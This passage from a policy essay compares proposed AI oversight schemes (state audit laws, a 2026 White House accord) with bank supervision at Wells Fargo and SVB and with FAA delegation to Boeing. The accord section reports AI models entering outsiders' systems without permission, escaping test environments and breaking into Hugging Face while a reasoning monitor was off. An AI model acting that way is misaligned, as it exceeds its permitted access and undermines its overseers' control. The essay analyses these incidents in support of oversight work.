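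In the two-developer game, a firm takes care if its concern for safety and the expected cost of neglect add up to more than 3. Suppose its governance contributes 1.5 and the threat of lawsuits contributes 2, for a total of 3.5, so the firm takes care. Under the safe harbour, a careless firm faces those lawsuits only if its certifier discovers the neglect and withdraws the firm's protection, which weakens the deterrent.

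| Certifier | Chance of discovering neglect | Expected cost of lawsuits | Total with governance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 | Careful |
| Lenient | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | Fast |

The exchange is therefore much more dangerous if certifiers are lenient, and the firm has a reason to choose a lenient one. Even the strict certifier in this example deters slightly less than the lawsuits alone did. A certifier could still do better than the courts if it found dangers that the firm had missed, or if victims could rarely prove their claims. But if victims could rarely prove their claims, the safe harbour would be worth less to developers, and fewer would pay for certification. The best argument for the exchange is that developers also value relief from legal fees and uncertainty, and they can get this relief without victims losing an equal amount.

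California dropped the safe harbour, which kept victims' right to sue but gave developers little reason to hire an IVO. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the two bills, according to KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité*. Their support suggests that large developers will endorse outside checks without legal protection in return, although supporting a voluntary law commits them to almost nothing.

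Newsom's executive order may lead to a stronger system. It required the agency to recommend by 16 November whether IVOs could work inside frontier developers and verify their safety frameworks and risk assessments. If the state made these checks compulsory, its system would be closer to Clark and Hadfield's market than to Ball's exchange, and the state would no longer need to offer developers protection from lawsuits to get them to take part.

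## The White House accord of 2026: voluntary audits and board committees

California's new laws regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire them. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's new preferred term for AI, with the president. Each company agreed to let outside auditors check its safety controls and to have a committee of its directors ensure that it fixes any faults. No law requires the companies to make these commitments, so their value depends on what the companies do next and on whether anyone can use other laws to enforce them.

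### Four layers

The accord's commitments fill a single page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises to run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical threats. An internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board will receive all the reports and make sure the company corrects the faults they describe.

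The companies also promise that their models will not hack into other systems or enter them in unintended ways. Three signatories had recently seen their models do this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outsiders' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

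OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face illustrates what each layer could add. A control, such as a block on internet access, should keep a model inside its test. But controls can fail or be off. OpenAI's monitor of its models' written reasoning was off, and an internal team that checked the monitor would notice. The team might hesitate, though, to delay a colleague's project, and OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test in June. An outside auditor has less reason to protect the staff but can only report a fault, while a board committee can order the chief executive to fix it.

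The layers work best if they miss different faults. Suppose the controls, the internal team and the auditor each miss 30 percent of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss a fault only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if the team and the auditor both rely on logs that the controls produce, all three miss any fault that leaves no trace in the logs. In the worst case, 30 percent of faults would go unnoticed. An auditor who runs new tests is therefore much more useful than one who reads the company's records.

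Audits under the accord cover only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company that intends its controls to do little could pass easily, even with a very good auditor. The state laws on safety frameworks have the same weakness.

### The three lines model and Sarbanes-Oxley

Large companies have long divided responsibility for risk in a similar way. The Institute of Internal Auditors calls its version the Three Lines Model. Operating staff and their managers run the business and control its risks. Specialists in risk and compliance advise these managers and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board, so that managers cannot suppress their findings. External auditors are not part of the three lines.

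The accord's controls correspond to the work of operating staff, and its internal team most resembles internal audit. Nobody clearly has the specialists' job of arguing with managers about how much risk to take, a role for which the EU's code suggests a chief risk officer. In the earlier example, the internal team could confirm that the company had measured the safety margin correctly, but would have no clear authority to object that the margin was too small. The accord also doesn't specify who sets the team's budget and pay. If the head of product does, the team's members have a reason to be lenient, even though they report to the board committee.

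The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer precedent for the auditor and the committee. Congress passed it after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and other firms. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if its audit was critical. The Act took the choice of auditor away from executives at listed companies and gave it to a committee of independent directors, who may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company. Managers must assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the auditor must give a separate opinion on those controls.

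| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The board's audit committee | The company, with no rule about who decides |
| Who checks the auditor? | A national board that inspects audit firms | Nobody |
| Which standards apply? | Public auditing standards | Standards the companies plan to develop together |
| Who sees the auditor's opinion? | Investors and the public | The board committee |
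| Who is personally responsible? | The chief executive and finance chief, who certify the accounts | Nobody |

The companies could easily close some of these gaps by letting their board committees choose the auditors and by publishing the auditors' conclusions. Standards will take longer to develop. Financial auditors check controls meant to produce accurate accounts, and accounting rules define what accurate accounts are, but no comparable rules define a safe model.

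### The December milestones

In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and helps run its working group on the accord. Another leader, Emil Michael, will build a system through which developers warn the government about breaches and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But its first official meeting, on 15 October, did not cover any new laws or rules.

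The task force has 120 days from that meeting to work out how the government should handle AI. A report commissioned at the meeting from the president's science advisers will cover "model control and accountability" among other risks, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and set dates for the accord's main promises. CNA (2026) published a Reuters summary of the White House statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a fuller version of the sentence on technical controls.

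| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

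The deadlines make the accord easier to check. A journalist can ask in January for the name of a company's auditor, whereas in September the company could still claim to be working towards an audit. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement.

These milestones are mostly early steps, however. The companies must announce a timetable for the technical controls by the end of December, but they have no deadline for getting the controls working or completing the first audit. Auditors may also start work a month before the minimum standards exist, although they could help write those standards. The wording is weakest for the committee's meeting, which is odd because a company can usually gather a few directors within days.

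The task force's 120 days end around 12 February, less than two weeks after the last deadline, so it could check which companies kept their promises before it finishes its work. If a company missed a deadline, the task force's response would be the first test of its warning.

### What the accord leaves out

The National Law Review points out that the accord contains no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It also sets no qualifications for auditors, does not define their independence or methods, and does not require their reports to be published. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor appointed by the government.

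A company could therefore keep every promise and still neglect safety. Suppose it hires a small consultancy for two weeks, and the consultancy finds three serious faults. The board committee reads the report and accepts the chief executive's assurance that staff will fix the faults after the launch. Nobody outside the company learns of the report, and the model goes on sale the next day. The committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes the faults, but the accord sets no deadline.

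*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by a technology auditor, argues that thorough auditors may lose business to less thorough ones and calls for rules to protect careful auditors from being undercut. Developers choose and pay their auditors under the accord, which creates the same conflict of interest as California's laws.

The companies promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually fill some of these gaps. But competition law makes such meetings risky. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement on how to test models is probably easier to defend than one to delay them, because a delay directly reduces what customers can buy. The companies may therefore avoid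 the commitments that would most relieve competitive pressure. A statute could impose a common delay without requiring competitors to agree on one.

The accord also covers only its signatories. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and executives of the data company Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

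### An independent committee at Meta

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. It is unclear how independent a committee could be at Meta, because he controls its board elections. He owns about 13 percent of the company's shares but has about 60 percent of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each and most others carry one.

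Stock exchanges generally treat directors as independent if they do not work for the company and have no significant business ties to it. A Meta director can meet this definition and still owe her seat to Zuckerberg. If the chair of Meta's safety committee insists on delaying a model that Zuckerberg wants to release, he can replace her at the next annual election even if every other shareholder supports her. She might resist him anyway, especially if she cares more about her reputation than about her seat, but the rest of the committee would know the risk of resisting him.

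Founder control can also protect safety. If Zuckerberg decided to delay a model for a year, no fund manager could vote him out. The committee would be most useful if he were undecided or badly informed, because its members could bring him evidence that his managers had left out, and least useful if he had already decided to take the risk.

Other companies share this problem. The two founders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, together hold about half of its votes, and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. At Anthropic, however, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the directors. A committee of those directors would depend less on the founders than one at Meta would.

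Meta already has a board committee with stronger protection, but it oversees privacy. Under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, an independent nominating committee chooses the privacy committee's members, and only a supermajority can remove them. An outside assessor reports to the committee, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company complies, and he could face criminal penalties for certifying falsely.

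These terms closely resemble the accord's four layers, with a regulator added. In 2023 the FTC still accused Meta of breaking the order, citing gaps that the assessor had found in its privacy programme. Meta denied wrongdoing. But the assessor's findings went to an agency that could act on them, which the accord lacks.

### How a voluntary promise can acquire legal force

Meta's privacy committee exists because the company was accused of breaking its promises. In 2012 the FTC settled charges that the company, then called Facebook, had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly shared it. No statute had required Facebook to make that promise. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated the 2012 settlement.

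Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, but to prove deception the FTC must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. The case would be simple if a developer told customers in January that an external auditor had approved its controls and no auditor had, whereas a promise of "robust" controls is much harder to disprove. The December deadlines matter legally as well as politically because they concern facts that a court can check.

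This route's main weakness is that the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order, and the company faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if it breaks it. A company might therefore profit from one false assurance before facing a serious fine. State attorneys general can act faster under their own laws, as California did when it sued OpenAI partly over its public assurances about safety.

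The FTC was already investigating the industry when the companies signed the accord. On 30 September Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks. An inquiry does not mean the FTC has found a violation, and it may end without charges.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Companies therefore have reason to take the task force's requests seriously, since one of its leaders can recommend legal action against them. His dual role may also make the FTC less independent, because Trump created the task force to keep America ahead in AI, and a case against a signatory could embarrass the administration that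 negotiated the accord.

Shareholders of listed companies such as Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic could also sue under securities law. Suppose a company tells investors that its auditor found no serious faults, although its executives know that the auditor found three. If one of the faults later causes an accident and the share price falls by 20 percent, shareholders could sue for their losses. People injured in the accident could not use the same claim. Courts also often dismiss suits over vague statements, such as a general commitment to safety, so a company that said only that its committee would "aim to" meet would be difficult to sue if the committee never met.

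Customers can also write the accord's terms into their contracts. A federal agency that buys access to a model could require the developer to have a yearly audit, show the agency the report and fix serious faults within 60 days. If the developer knowingly lied about the audit to get paid, the federal False Claims Act could make it pay three times the government's loss. The government could set these terms without new legislation, but only for models it buys. It would also have to be willing to stop buying a model its staff relied on.

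State law provides a more direct route to enforcement. If a developer put the accord's promises into the safety framework that California requires it to follow, breaking them could lead to a penalty. A developer could avoid this risk by leaving the promises out, so its choice would be some evidence of how firmly it meant to keep them.

Congress could also make the accord compulsory. The accord says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Crowell & Moring note that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains many of the same principles, including internal risk management and outside evaluation. But the bill would limit state rules on audits. If Congress copied the accord without adding standards for auditors, the federal law could be weaker than Illinois's.

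### The case for self-policing

Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves and that the accord was "morally binding". He has argued that the United States cannot let China take the lead, and has called warnings about AI a hoax. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets the accord as a sign that the country will stick to self-regulation.

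There are better arguments for the accord than the claim that the danger is a hoax. Like the state laws, it leaves the technical details to developers, so it should not go out of date as quickly as a detailed rule would. The signatories also agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas Illinois does not require audits until 2028. Because six companies made the same promise, each has less reason to fear that an audit will put it at a disadvantage.

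The critics mainly object that commercial pressure will be strongest when the promises are most expensive to keep. Hiring an auditor costs little compared with delaying a model, and the accord never clearly requires a delay. Some of the oversight in the accord also isn't new to the companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company already had a safety committee that could halt releases.

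The record of earlier promises is also mixed. In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from many of the same companies. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average company earned slightly more than half of the available points, and 11 earned none for protecting their models from theft. The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more in private. Without compulsory disclosure, the public cannot tell whether a company has privately kept its promises.

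In the two-developer game, the accord's auditors could raise *p*, the chance that a regulator detects neglect, but only if a regulator receives their reports. Even then, the expected fine, *pF*, stays at zero as long as the accord carries no penalty. Auditors would matter more if another law punished the neglect they found. A legislature that wanted to pass such a law could cite the signatories' statement that these controls are critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies". The signatories would find it hard to argue that a law requiring the same controls was unnecessary, though they could still oppose its standards and fines.

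## Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank: bank rules that depend on the quality of management

Under the White House accord, no government agency judges whether a company governs itself well. In American banking, government examiners have for decades graded a bank's management as well as its finances, and a poor grade can keep the bank out of new businesses and raise the price of its deposit insurance. This is structure-based treatment, meaning that a company's legal burdens or benefits depend on its internal governance. Regulators limited Wells Fargo's growth for seven years because of bad governance. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had similar faults, and its examiners knew about them, but the bank collapsed before the examiners made it fix them.

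### How examiners grade a bank

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks, and shares the supervision of the banks themselves with other agencies. The Federal Reserve describes three grading systems that applied to SVB or its holding company:

| System | Applies to | What examiners grade | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELS | Insured banks | Capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity, sensitivity to market risk | 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) |
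| RFI | Holding companies with less than $100 billion of assets | Risk management, financial condition, danger to the group's banks from its other businesses | 1 to 5 |
| LFI | Holding companies above that size | Capital, liquidity, governance and controls | Broadly Meets Expectations, Conditionally Meets Expectations, Deficient-1, Deficient-2 |

At a large bank, a dedicated team of examiners meets managers regularly and reads their internal risk reports. Examiners also ask several banks the same questions at once to compare the answers. When they find a fault, they issue a formal finding that requires the bank to correct it, immediately if the fault is serious.

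The grades have legal effects. A holding company may expand into businesses such as insurance underwriting and securities dealing only if it and its banks are "well capitalized" and "well managed". If it loses its "well managed" status, it must agree with the Federal Reserve on a plan to regain it. Until it does, it needs permission to enter or buy more of these businesses. If it has not regained the status after 180 days, the Federal Reserve can make it leave those businesses or sell its banks. The Federal Reserve must also consider the quality of management before it approves a bank merger.

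The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges a badly managed bank more for deposit insurance because it uses a weighted average of the six CAMELS grades to set premiums. Management counts for 25 percent of that average, as much as capital. If the management grade worsens from 2 to 3, the average rises by 0.25, even if the bank's finances have not changed.

Supervisors normally keep the grades secret, partly to avoid frightening depositors. Customers and investors therefore cannot punish a bank for a bad grade, so the pressure on its directors has to come from the supervisor.

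### What went wrong at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo set demanding sales goals for its branch staff, and employees met them by opening accounts that customers had not requested. The bank later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts may have been unauthorised. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, faulted both the sales practices and the bank's oversight of them in its *Consent Order* (2016).

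In February 2018 the Federal Reserve added a penalty it had never used before, barring Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion of assets (Los Angeles Times, *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses*, 2018). The bank could still take deposits and make loans within that limit.

The Federal Reserve blamed the board as well as the managers. It announced in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) that it had written to every director to say that the board had fallen short. In a letter to John Stumpf, who had been both chairman and chief executive, it accused him of having "resisted attempts by other directors to hold executives accountable" (quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve’s Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, 2018). The bank announced that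 it would replace four directors that year, although the order did not formally require it to.

### What the bank had to change

Every Wells Fargo director had to sign the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018). It gave the bank 60 days to submit two plans, one to make the board more effective and one to improve how the bank managed compliance and operational risk. The board had to ensure that risk staff had enough authority and resources. Those responsible for compliance and operational risk needed their own reporting lines to the chief risk officer and the board, independent of the businesses they checked. Pay had to include consequences for breaking rules and for bad risk outcomes.

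Once the Federal Reserve had approved the plans, Wells Fargo could not change them without permission. The state laws on safety frameworks do not require AI developers to get permission before changing their frameworks. Wells Fargo's board also had to send a progress report every quarter.

The order required two reviews by outside experts, the first to check whether the bank had made the improvements and the second to check whether they worked and would last. The bank hired the reviewers, but the Federal Reserve could reject them or the proposed scope of their work. It received their results and could order more reviews. It also did its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025). These terms reduce the kind of conflict of interest found in California's AI audits, because a reviewer who was too lenient would still have to satisfy the regulator.

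The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the first review, but the cap lasted until 30 May 2025. The Board of Governors found that the bank had met the conditions in the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order*. The vote to remove the cap was unanimous, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The original order's other terms stayed in force until March 2026, after the second review. The Federal Reserve (2026) said the repairs had taken "nearly a decade".

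### Why a growth limit differs from a fine

Wells Fargo expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, according to Zee Business' *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*. That was less than the bank's settlement with federal regulators in April 2018, which Mortgage Daily's *$1 Billion Wells Settlement Finalized* (2018) put at $1 billion. But the settlement was a single payment, and the cap lasted more than seven years. Even if the yearly cost had stayed at the 2018 estimate, the cap would have cost $2.2 billion to $2.9 billion in total.

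The yearly cost of the cap probably rose. If the bank would otherwise have grown by 4 percent a year, it would have missed out on $78 billion of assets after one year and about $616 billion after seven. A regulator that imposes a cap therefore does not have to calculate the right fine in advance, because the penalty grows for as long as the board delays.

Once a company has paid a fine, its only remaining reason to repair its governance is also to avoid another fine. The cap would end only when the bank's directors satisfied the Federal Reserve that they had fixed the problem. It also stopped the growth that the bank had pursued at the expense of its controls.

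The cap also changed what investors wanted from the board, because Wells Fargo could not grow until its directors improved the bank's controls. An American Banker article describes shareholders as anxiously watching the bank's progress, and credits the cap with forcing directors and executives to deal with the problems. OpenAI's investors opposed a cautious board in 2023, but a limit on new releases could give an AI developer's investors a similar reason to support one.

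It is hard to know how much of the improvement the cap caused, because other agencies also had orders against Wells Fargo and the bank changed its chief executive more than once. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited management, the board and "strict supervision holding the firm accountable", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *FRB Lifts Asset Growth Restrictions on Wells Fargo following Management Reforms*. The bank also kept incurring penalties, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interests, according to a letter to the Federal Reserve from House Financial Services Committee Democrats.

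A cap can also hurt customers who did nothing wrong. In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Reserve amended the order so that certain emergency loans to businesses did not count towards the limit. Without this change, Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest lenders, might have had to turn businesses away. A regulator that limits the growth of an essential company may have to choose between making exceptions and harming the public.

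### Silicon Valley Bank's grades

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invested in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as they deposited the money they had raised. Most of this money was uninsured because the deposits exceeded the insurance limit. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss on the sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, and California closed the bank that day.

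The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure contains details of supervision that are usually secret. Together with the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the same review, it allows a comparison of what examiners knew with the grades they gave:

| Date | Grade for management or governance | What examiners had found |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Satisfactory (2) | Independent risk staff lacked authority, tools and resources |
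| May 2021 | Satisfactory (2) | Managers tended to react to risks instead of anticipating them |
| November 2021 | No new grade | Six faults in how the bank planned for withdrawals |
| May 2022 | No new grade | Inadequate board oversight, an ineffective risk programme and weak internal audit |
| August 2022 | Less than satisfactory (3) for the bank, Deficient-1 for its holding company | The same governance faults |
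| March 2023 | Unchanged | 31 uncorrected findings, about three times as many as at similar banks |

The August 2022 downgrade was Silicon Valley Bank's first of any kind since at least 2017. Examiners then began to draft an agreement that would have required the bank to have qualified risk and audit committees and to take risk into account when setting pay. They were still drafting it more than seven months later, and the draft that the Federal Reserve (2023) published is dated the day the bank failed.

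Making legal privileges depend on good management also did little to restrain SVB. When the bank applied in February 2021 to merge with Boston Private, a company with $10.5 billion of assets, its satisfactory grade supported the application, and the Board of Governors approved the merger in June. SVB later wanted to invest another $1.8 billion in its British subsidiary. The examiner responsible for SVB and an analyst at the Board both advised against it, but staff decided they did not have enough grounds to object. Even a refusal would not have addressed the main danger, because most of SVB's growth came from deposits, which a bank does not need to be "well managed" to accept.

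### Bonuses on the day of the failure

SVB paid its senior executives for short-term results. Their cash bonuses and share awards depended on the bank's return on equity and its return to shareholders, so they had a financial reason to ignore risks that would appear later. In 2021 several executives missed their goal of building a risk programme suitable for a large bank. Only the chief risk officer was paid less as a result, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

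The chair of the SVB board's pay committee told examiners that its members had known the risk programme was weak but had not cut bonuses because they feared that executives, who already earned less than their peers elsewhere, would leave. The executives apparently had not threatened to do so, unlike OpenAI's staff, who in 2023 threatened in writing to leave.

Silicon Valley Bank promised in August 2022 to consider risk when deciding pay. It was still designing the new system in January 2023, when the committee approved cash bonuses for senior executives. The bank paid some of these bonuses on 10 March, the day it failed.

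### Why the faults had no timely consequence

In May 2021, examiners kept SVB's management grade at 2, partly because the bank was earning well and its poor risk management had not yet caused losses. But a bank that takes more risk often earns more until those risks lead to losses, so good profits were weak evidence of good management.

A larger team of examiners took over in 2021 and soon found serious weaknesses, but was reluctant to change a grade that was only months old. The Federal Reserve postponed the next grades by six months so that the team could collect more evidence. Examiners also accepted progress in place of compliance. The bank broke a federal rule by having no chief risk officer from April to December 2022, but examiners did not cite it for the violation because it was trying to fill the post.

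Federal Reserve policy also contributed. Congress relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, and the Federal Reserve raised its threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. This delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years. Staff told the reviewers they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. Planned hours of supervision at SVB fell by over 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, while the bank grew quickly.

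The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own conduct, although it used staff who had not supervised SVB. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that they had less than seven weeks and the benefit of hindsight. But the Federal Reserve's inspector general reached a similar conclusion, finding in *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) that supervision had not changed as the bank became riskier.

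Critics of the review think that examiners paid too much attention to management, not too little. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), one witness argued that supervision had become like management consulting and should concentrate on a bank's core financial risks. The open findings partly support him. Five of the 31 were about controlling access to computer systems, and only one was about how the bank modelled interest-rate risk, which led to its losses.

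However, bad governance explains why SVB did not deal with that risk. The bank had exceeded its own limit on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers brought the figure back under the limit by changing what their model assumed about deposits, but the real risk remained. An examiner who checked only whether the figure was under the limit would have missed the problem. Exposing it took a question about governance, such as who had approved the new assumption and whether the board understood it.

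A growth cap would have helped most before 2022, since SVB's deposits were already falling by the time of the downgrade. In his cover letter to the review, Barr suggested other consequences for badly governed banks, which might have to hold more capital or cash, or limit dividends and bonuses, until they improved (Federal Reserve 2023). Extra cash would have made it easier for SVB to pay depositors, and limits on bonuses would have given its executives a personal reason to correct the faults.

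### The change to "well managed" in 2025

In November 2025 the Federal Reserve made it easier for large holding companies to count as well managed. Previously, a company needed one of the top two grades in each of capital, liquidity and governance. Now it can have a Deficient-1 in one of the three, but a Deficient-2 in any of them still disqualifies it.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that the old test did not reflect the real condition of banks. In the first half of 2024, about two-thirds of large institutions had an unsatisfactory grade, yet most met expectations for capital and liquidity. A test that most large banks fail does little to distinguish dangerous banks from sound ones, and it can stop a healthy bank from expanding because examiners dislike its procedures. Governance grades also depend more on examiners' opinions than measures of capital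 do.

Barr voted against the change. The main argument for his position is that poor management often becomes visible before a bank loses money, so it should have consequences while the finances still look good. SVB's last grades support this argument. In August 2022, seven months before SVB collapsed, its holding company had a Deficient-1 for governance and satisfactory grades for capital and liquidity, so it failed the old test but would have passed the new one.

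SVB collapsed under the old test, so that comparison does not prove the old test was effective. Supervisors also graded SVB's capital and liquidity too generously, and with accurate grades it might have failed either test. But the new test depends more on supervisors getting those two grades right. It also lets a bank with sound finances keep its right to expand while leaving a serious governance fault uncorrected.

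### Naming the person responsible

Grades and caps apply to a whole company, so individual executives can blame one another for a failure. The United Kingdom addressed this with its Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Parliament created it after few senior bankers faced personal penalties for the 2008 financial crisis.

A bank must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and show regulators how the managers' responsibilities fit together. Regulators must approve the most senior people before they start. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but only if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. At SVB, such a statement would have identified which executive had to explain the breaches of the interest rate limit.

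The case of the bank TSB shows how a regulator can hold a manager personally responsible for a failure. In 2018 TSB moved to new computer systems, and the move locked many customers out of their accounts. TSB paid a fine of about £49 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not adequately supervised an important supplier. His statement of responsibilities made it difficult to argue that someone else was responsible for supervising the supplier.

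In the authority's 2020 evaluation of the regime, around 95 percent of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and nobody measured whether they took fewer bad risks. Fines on individuals have been rare, perhaps because managers have become more careful, or because regulators find it hard to prove what steps would have been reasonable. The regime also produces a lot of paperwork, and in July 2025 the UK government set out to halve the burden on firms.

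The EU's code of practice for AI calls for developers to assign responsibility for risk in much the same way, but the AI Act does not let the European Commission fine a head of product or a chief risk officer. If an executive neglected that responsibility, the developer's shareholders would pay for any fine, and the executive might still keep the bonus from an early launch.

### What AI supervisors lack

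Bank examiners have far better access than anyone who supervises AI developers. At the largest American banks, some examiners work on site all year. A team of about 20 supervised SVB alone, whereas the EU code's drafters wanted 100 people for the AI Office's whole safety unit. A bank also cannot refuse a supervisor, while AI developers choose which embedded evaluators to admit.

Bank examiners also have agreed ways to measure much of what they supervise, such as a bank's capital. An AI supervisor could grade a developer's governance, but if it doubted the grade, it would have no similarly reliable measure of the safety of the developer's models to check it against.

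Even agreed measures can mislead. One common measure of a bank's stability is the share of its funding that comes from ordinary deposits. SVB looked stable by this measure, which did not show how many of those deposits were large and uninsured. Examiners could learn this from SVB's failure and look for the same weakness at other banks. Banking has a long record of such failures, and the Federal Reserve had already rebuilt its supervision of the largest banks after the 2008 crisis.

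That record did not prepare examiners for the speed of SVB's collapse. When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, depositors withdrew $19 billion over 16 days, less than half of what SVB's depositors withdrew in one day. AI supervisors have only a few years of incidents to learn from, and no developer has yet caused a catastrophe. They would have to penalise bad governance before it had done serious damage, while the company was still growing and profitable. SVB's examiners were unwilling to do that even though they had a century of bank failures to draw on.

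## Boeing and the FAA: safety certification delegated to a company's own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of manufacturers like Boeing decide on its behalf whether an aircraft meets the safety rules, whereas bank examiners work for the government. Boeing's employees did most of this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then gave more protection to employees who certify aircraft for the FAA, and shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety.

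### How delegation works

A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval for a new design, its production system and each finished aircraft. The company must show that it meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Federal law allows the agency to delegate these findings, and it has done so for more than 50 years. The FAA delegates because it has few engineers of its own, and because the people who design a flight control system usually understand it better than a government inspector can.

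Under the older form of delegation, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a system under which it authorises whole companies, and experienced companies appoint and manage the staff who make the findings. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that about 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, so each engineer had more than 60 delegated staff to oversee. Boeing managers and advisers also acted as intermediaries between those staff and the FAA, partly to reduce the number of inquiries the agency received.

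The FAA meant to delegate approval of low-risk, well-understood designs and have its own engineers review whatever was new or critical to safety, but in practice it delegated far more. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

Delegation has a respectable safety record. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while flying more than 10 million flights a year. But most of those flights used designs with years of service behind them, so the record is weaker evidence of how well unfamiliar features were assessed under the newer system.

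### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

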